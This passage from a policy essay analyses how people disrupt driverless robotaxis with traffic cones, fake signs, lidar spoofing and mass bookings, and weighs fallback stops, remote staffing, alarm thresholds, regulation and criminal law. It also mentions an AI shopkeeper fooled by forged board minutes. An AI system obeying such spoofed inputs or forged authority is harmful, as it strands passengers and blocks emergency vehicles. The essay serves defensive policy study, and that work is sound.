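which means q must be above 0.1%. If 1% of doubts reflect real danger, the car should stop. Pranksters would have to cause nine false doubts for every ordinary one before q fell to 0.1% and driving on became equally good. Occasional gaming therefore doesn't justify giving up the fallback.

The calculation assumes that every stop does the same harm, but each stop does more harm when more cars stop together. One stopped car delays the people behind it, while dozens can keep ambulances out of a district.

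Where the car stops also matters. California asks companies to describe how a failing car will move a safe distance from traffic "to the extent practicable". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, wants a firmer minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably doesn't deserve the industry's "level 4" label, which is for cars that can reach safety without human help, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

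The table compares the main responses. Its entries are inferences from how the attacks work, because no operator has published a trial comparing them.

| Response | After an ordinary error | Against someone who wants the car to stop | Against someone who hides an obstacle | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Usually avoids a crash but blocks traffic | Gives the attacker what they want | Works only if the car notices that something is wrong | Working brakes |
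| Pull over and stop | Blocks less traffic | Reduces the disruption, unless people surround the car | Works only if the car notices that something is wrong | Free space at the roadside |
| Continue slowly | Risks a low-speed crash | Makes false obstacles less useful | Shortens the braking distance | Sensors that still work |
| Human takeover | Can resolve unusual scenes | Helps if staff may do what the car may not | Helps if the person can see the obstacle | Enough staff and a good connection |

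Continuing slowly is attractive because halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, but it has not published results. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies in July 2026, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. The two incidents may have had different causes, but Waymo's December fixes had not ended mass stoppages.

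A bolder car can also fail to stop when it should. The same month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers about cars that drove through emergency scenes and ignored flares and traffic cones. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* describes the letter. Making cars disregard cones to defeat pranksters would worsen this problem.

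### How many remote staff an attack would require

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when requests arrive separately. If many cars need help together, the time to clear the queue is roughly

cars × minutes per car ÷ staff.

The table assumes that each car needs five minutes of attention and that staff have nothing else to do. The middle row is close to the size of Waymo's Bay Area fleet, which has more than 800 cars according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

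| Cars stopped at once | Time to clear the queue with 70 staff | Staff needed to clear it in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 minutes | 25 |
| 800 | About 1 hour | 400 |
| 3,000 | About 3.6 hours | 1,500 |

The real figures for a serious stoppage could be worse. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. Half of the company's remote workforce is overseas. If half of the people on duty are too, at most about 35 of them could move a car, and clearing 800 cars would take nearly two hours.

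Human Progress, a website that favours new technology, says Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, and have since relaxed the rule. At the original ratio, the queue in the example would clear in 15 minutes however large the fleet. But Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, and most would usually have nothing to do.

The blackout suggests that the queue is a real problem. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, counts 1,593 occasions when a Waymo stopped for at least two minutes. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the requests had overwhelmed its system. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City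 Hall* also cites a loss of mobile data as a cause, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. The two explanations call for different remedies, because extra staff can't help a car that has lost its connection.

Better queue management could replace some of the extra staff. Smith points out that the order in which staff free stopped robotaxis matters, because the cars blocked one another. He suspects that companies sort and assign requests badly when demand exceeds capacity. Operators can also send one instruction to many cars, as Waymo did when it eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

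Remote staff can make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, cites a federal investigation into a case where a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The report also cites research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. This limit is sensible because a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds at that speed, compared with 4 metres at 30 mph.

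None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often its staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how much spare capacity a company has to handle an attack.

### One true alarm in ten thousand

An operator could reduce the load on its staff by detecting attacks automatically. But even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal scenes, and that one scene in a million contains an attack. In 100 million scenes there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about a million normal scenes. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

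99 ÷ (99 + 999,999) ≈ 0.0099%,

or about 1 in 10,000.

A car that stopped at every alarm would stop by mistake about 10,000 times for each real attack. If it judged one scene a second, it would stop about every 100 seconds. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would raise about 30 false alarms a second, far more than 70 people could check.

Making the detector catch every attack would hardly help, because the false alarms come from normal scenes. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal scene in a million. Operators can get closer to that rate by combining detectors. If a second detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, about 1 in 100 alarms raised by both is correct. With a third, about half of the alarms raised by all three are correct. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because glare or heavy rain can trigger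 false alarms in all three at once.

Automatic responses to a single alarm should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. The car can record the scene, take another look, compare its sensors or slow down slightly. It should brake hard or call for help only on stronger evidence, such as several cars reporting the same anomaly in the same place. Otherwise, someone who learns what sets off the alarm can use it to stop the car.

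The same detector would be much more useful in a shop where one message in 100 is an attempt at manipulation. In 10,000 messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 attempts and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so half of its alarms would be correct. An AI shopkeeper can also hold a suspicious order until a person checks it, whereas a vehicle that stops to wait for a check can block a street.

### Limits on bookings and emergency orders

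Operators can rate-limit bookings without judging anyone's intentions. Waymo's limit on rides to one area, which ended the 50-booking prank, would work equally well against an attack and an innocent surge. The only evidence for this is that event and Waymo's description of it. Because the limit also shuts out real customers, it should cover as small an area and last as short a time as possible.

California has since given local emergency officials a similar control. They can send a company a geofencing message for an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This would have helped in the blackout. It also creates a new target, because someone who passed as an official could clear a district of robotaxis.

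The rules allow officials to use "commonly available communication methods", and two minutes leaves little time to check a sender. Officials must first notify a company that they want to use the system, so the company can agree with them on a way to verify their identity. Anthropic's shop had no agreed way to verify senders when a journalist sent it forged board minutes.

### Learning from incidents

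According to the Assembly paper, the DMV used to hear about stopped robotaxis mainly through social media and the news. Companies now have to report these "immobilizations", and the paper gives the 2023 traffic-cone protests as an example. A report must state how long the car was stopped, what the company did to move it, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped together with others from the same company.

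These reports will miss many relevant incidents. An immobilization counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Doug Fulop's robotaxi drove away by itself once his attacker moved, so a six-minute attack like that would not qualify. The Assembly paper's list of required details also omits whether a person caused the stop on purpose. Adding this detail would let the DMV count attacks separately from ordinary failures.

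Hard-braking reports have a similar gap. A company must report what type of object the car's software identified as the reason for braking, which could reveal false signs and false laser echoes. But this duty applies only to cars with a testing permit, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. It doesn't cover a robotaxi in commercial service that brakes because somebody jumps in front of it.

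Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company then has 72 hours to respond. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date, whereas the Assembly paper gives 1 January. The rules set no penalty, and according to the Assembly paper, it is unclear what the DMV will do with the notices.

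Weak penalties matter because other people bear much of the burden of a stopped car. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency department, testified that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked to be able to move its cars and that it wanted to limit the use of this feature. Smith told Transport Topics that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. Charging companies for each rescue would restore some of that incentive and give them a reason to make their cars harder for people to stop.

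Operators already charge their own customers for messes, as Tesla does with cleaning fees of $50 to $150. Such fees can deter riders because the company knows who booked the car, but they don't deter a stranger who stops the car with a traffic cone.

Smith wants companies to explain after an incident what happened, what they still don't know and what they will change, and to confirm when they have made those changes. Within days of the blackout, Waymo explained the cause and described some planned changes. A fuller account would also help other operators, whose cars may have the same weakness.

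### Network security and attacks through the sensors

Most rules on vehicle security concern people who break into a car's electronics or communications. Operators can counter these intrusions with passwords, encryption and software patches. These measures don't help against false signs or cones, because a car's camera has to accept light from anywhere and a stop sign carries nothing to authenticate it. A car could meet every network security requirement and still stop when someone puts a cone on its bonnet.

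UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers in many markets to maintain a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, as Hong notes. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its example threats mainly concern communications, software and hardware, though they include at least one physical trick, using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. The United States doesn't apply the regulation. ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard, sets out how engineers should identify and reduce cybersecurity risks. Manufacturers decide which threats matter for each part, so one company might analyse lidar spoofing and another might not.

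Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which covers adversarial examples. This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

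Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to cars. They fall under the EU's vehicle rules, which lawmakers must adapt to take the Act's requirements into account. An AI shopkeeper would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

The taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives companies and regulators a shared vocabulary for adversarial examples and prompt injection, but it imposes no duties. It also doesn't cover a person who stands in front of a driverless car that detects them correctly.

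California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires companies to certify that their cars meet current industry standards for defending against "cyber-attacks, unauthorized intrusions, or false vehicle control commands". The state defines cybersecurity in nearly the same terms as the UN regulation. Under that definition, flooding a lidar with laser light might count as a threat to an electronic component, but a printed sign probably wouldn't, because every component would still work as designed.

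Federal rules require less. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, and they reported 927 in the year to June 2026. They don't have to include attacks that trap passengers without a collision in those reports. In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, the agency advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs and lidar spoofing. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a proposal for standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers.

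Louay Abdelkader of QNX, a company that sells software to carmakers, told Hong that policymakers too often treat safety and cybersecurity separately. He has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but sensor attacks illustrate his point. Safety engineers may leave these attacks out of their analysis because they are deliberate, and security engineers may do the same because nobody breaks into the software. A regulator could close this gap by requiring every safety case to cover deliberate deception and obstruction, whether or not the attacker tampers with the software.

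### Which offences fit

To charge people who game AI systems, prosecutors have to use offences written for other purposes. The different outcomes for Quinn in San Francisco and the egg thrower in Denver suggest that vandalism is the easiest to prove.

Blocking a robotaxi is harder to classify as an offence. California's Penal Code makes it an offence to wilfully and maliciously obstruct the movement of "any person" on a street. That applies to blocking a robotaxi with passengers inside, which might also amount to false imprisonment. If the car is empty, a prosecutor might have to argue that the offender obstructed the people stuck behind it.

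California's Vehicle Code prohibits unofficial signs that resemble official ones or attempt to direct traffic. A poster that people see as street art but a detector classifies as a stop sign may not "resemble" a stop sign in the sense lawmakers had in mind. The second part of the rule still seems to apply, because the poster's maker would be trying to direct traffic.

Lying to an AI seller can be fraud in some places even if no person reads the lie. England's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine designed to respond to them. By contrast, Britain's Online Safety Act places its duties on services, not on users such as children who fool an age check.

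Computer-crime law is a poor fit for most physical attacks. The main US statute punishes unauthorised access, and a person who holds up a misleading sign gains no access. The statute also covers intentionally damaging a computer by sending information or commands, but it appears unsettled whether showing a sign could count as sending them.

### Protest and research

A new offence of interfering with an AI system would be simpler to prosecute, but it could also apply to protesters and researchers. The 2023 cone protests, for example, drew attention to a weakness that companies would not discuss and regulators were not yet recording. Obstruction laws already apply to protesters who block human drivers, and there seems to be little reason to impose a heavier penalty for blocking an empty robotaxi. The best counterargument is that robotaxis are so easy to stop that ordinary penalties may not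 deter people.

Lawmakers could grade offences by the danger they create. Making a car fail to detect a pedestrian would be the most serious, trapping passengers would come next, and briefly stopping an empty car would be minor unless this delayed an emergency vehicle. This would leave room for protest without excusing the people who surrounded occupied cars.

Researchers need clearer legal protection, because the most informative tests involve real products. An exemption could require them to use equipment they own or have permission to use, work on a closed site and notify the maker. The tests of traffic signs and lidar on real cars were done on closed sites, with notice to the makers.

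In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, so a researcher who tested a false sign on a public road could still face charges under traffic law.
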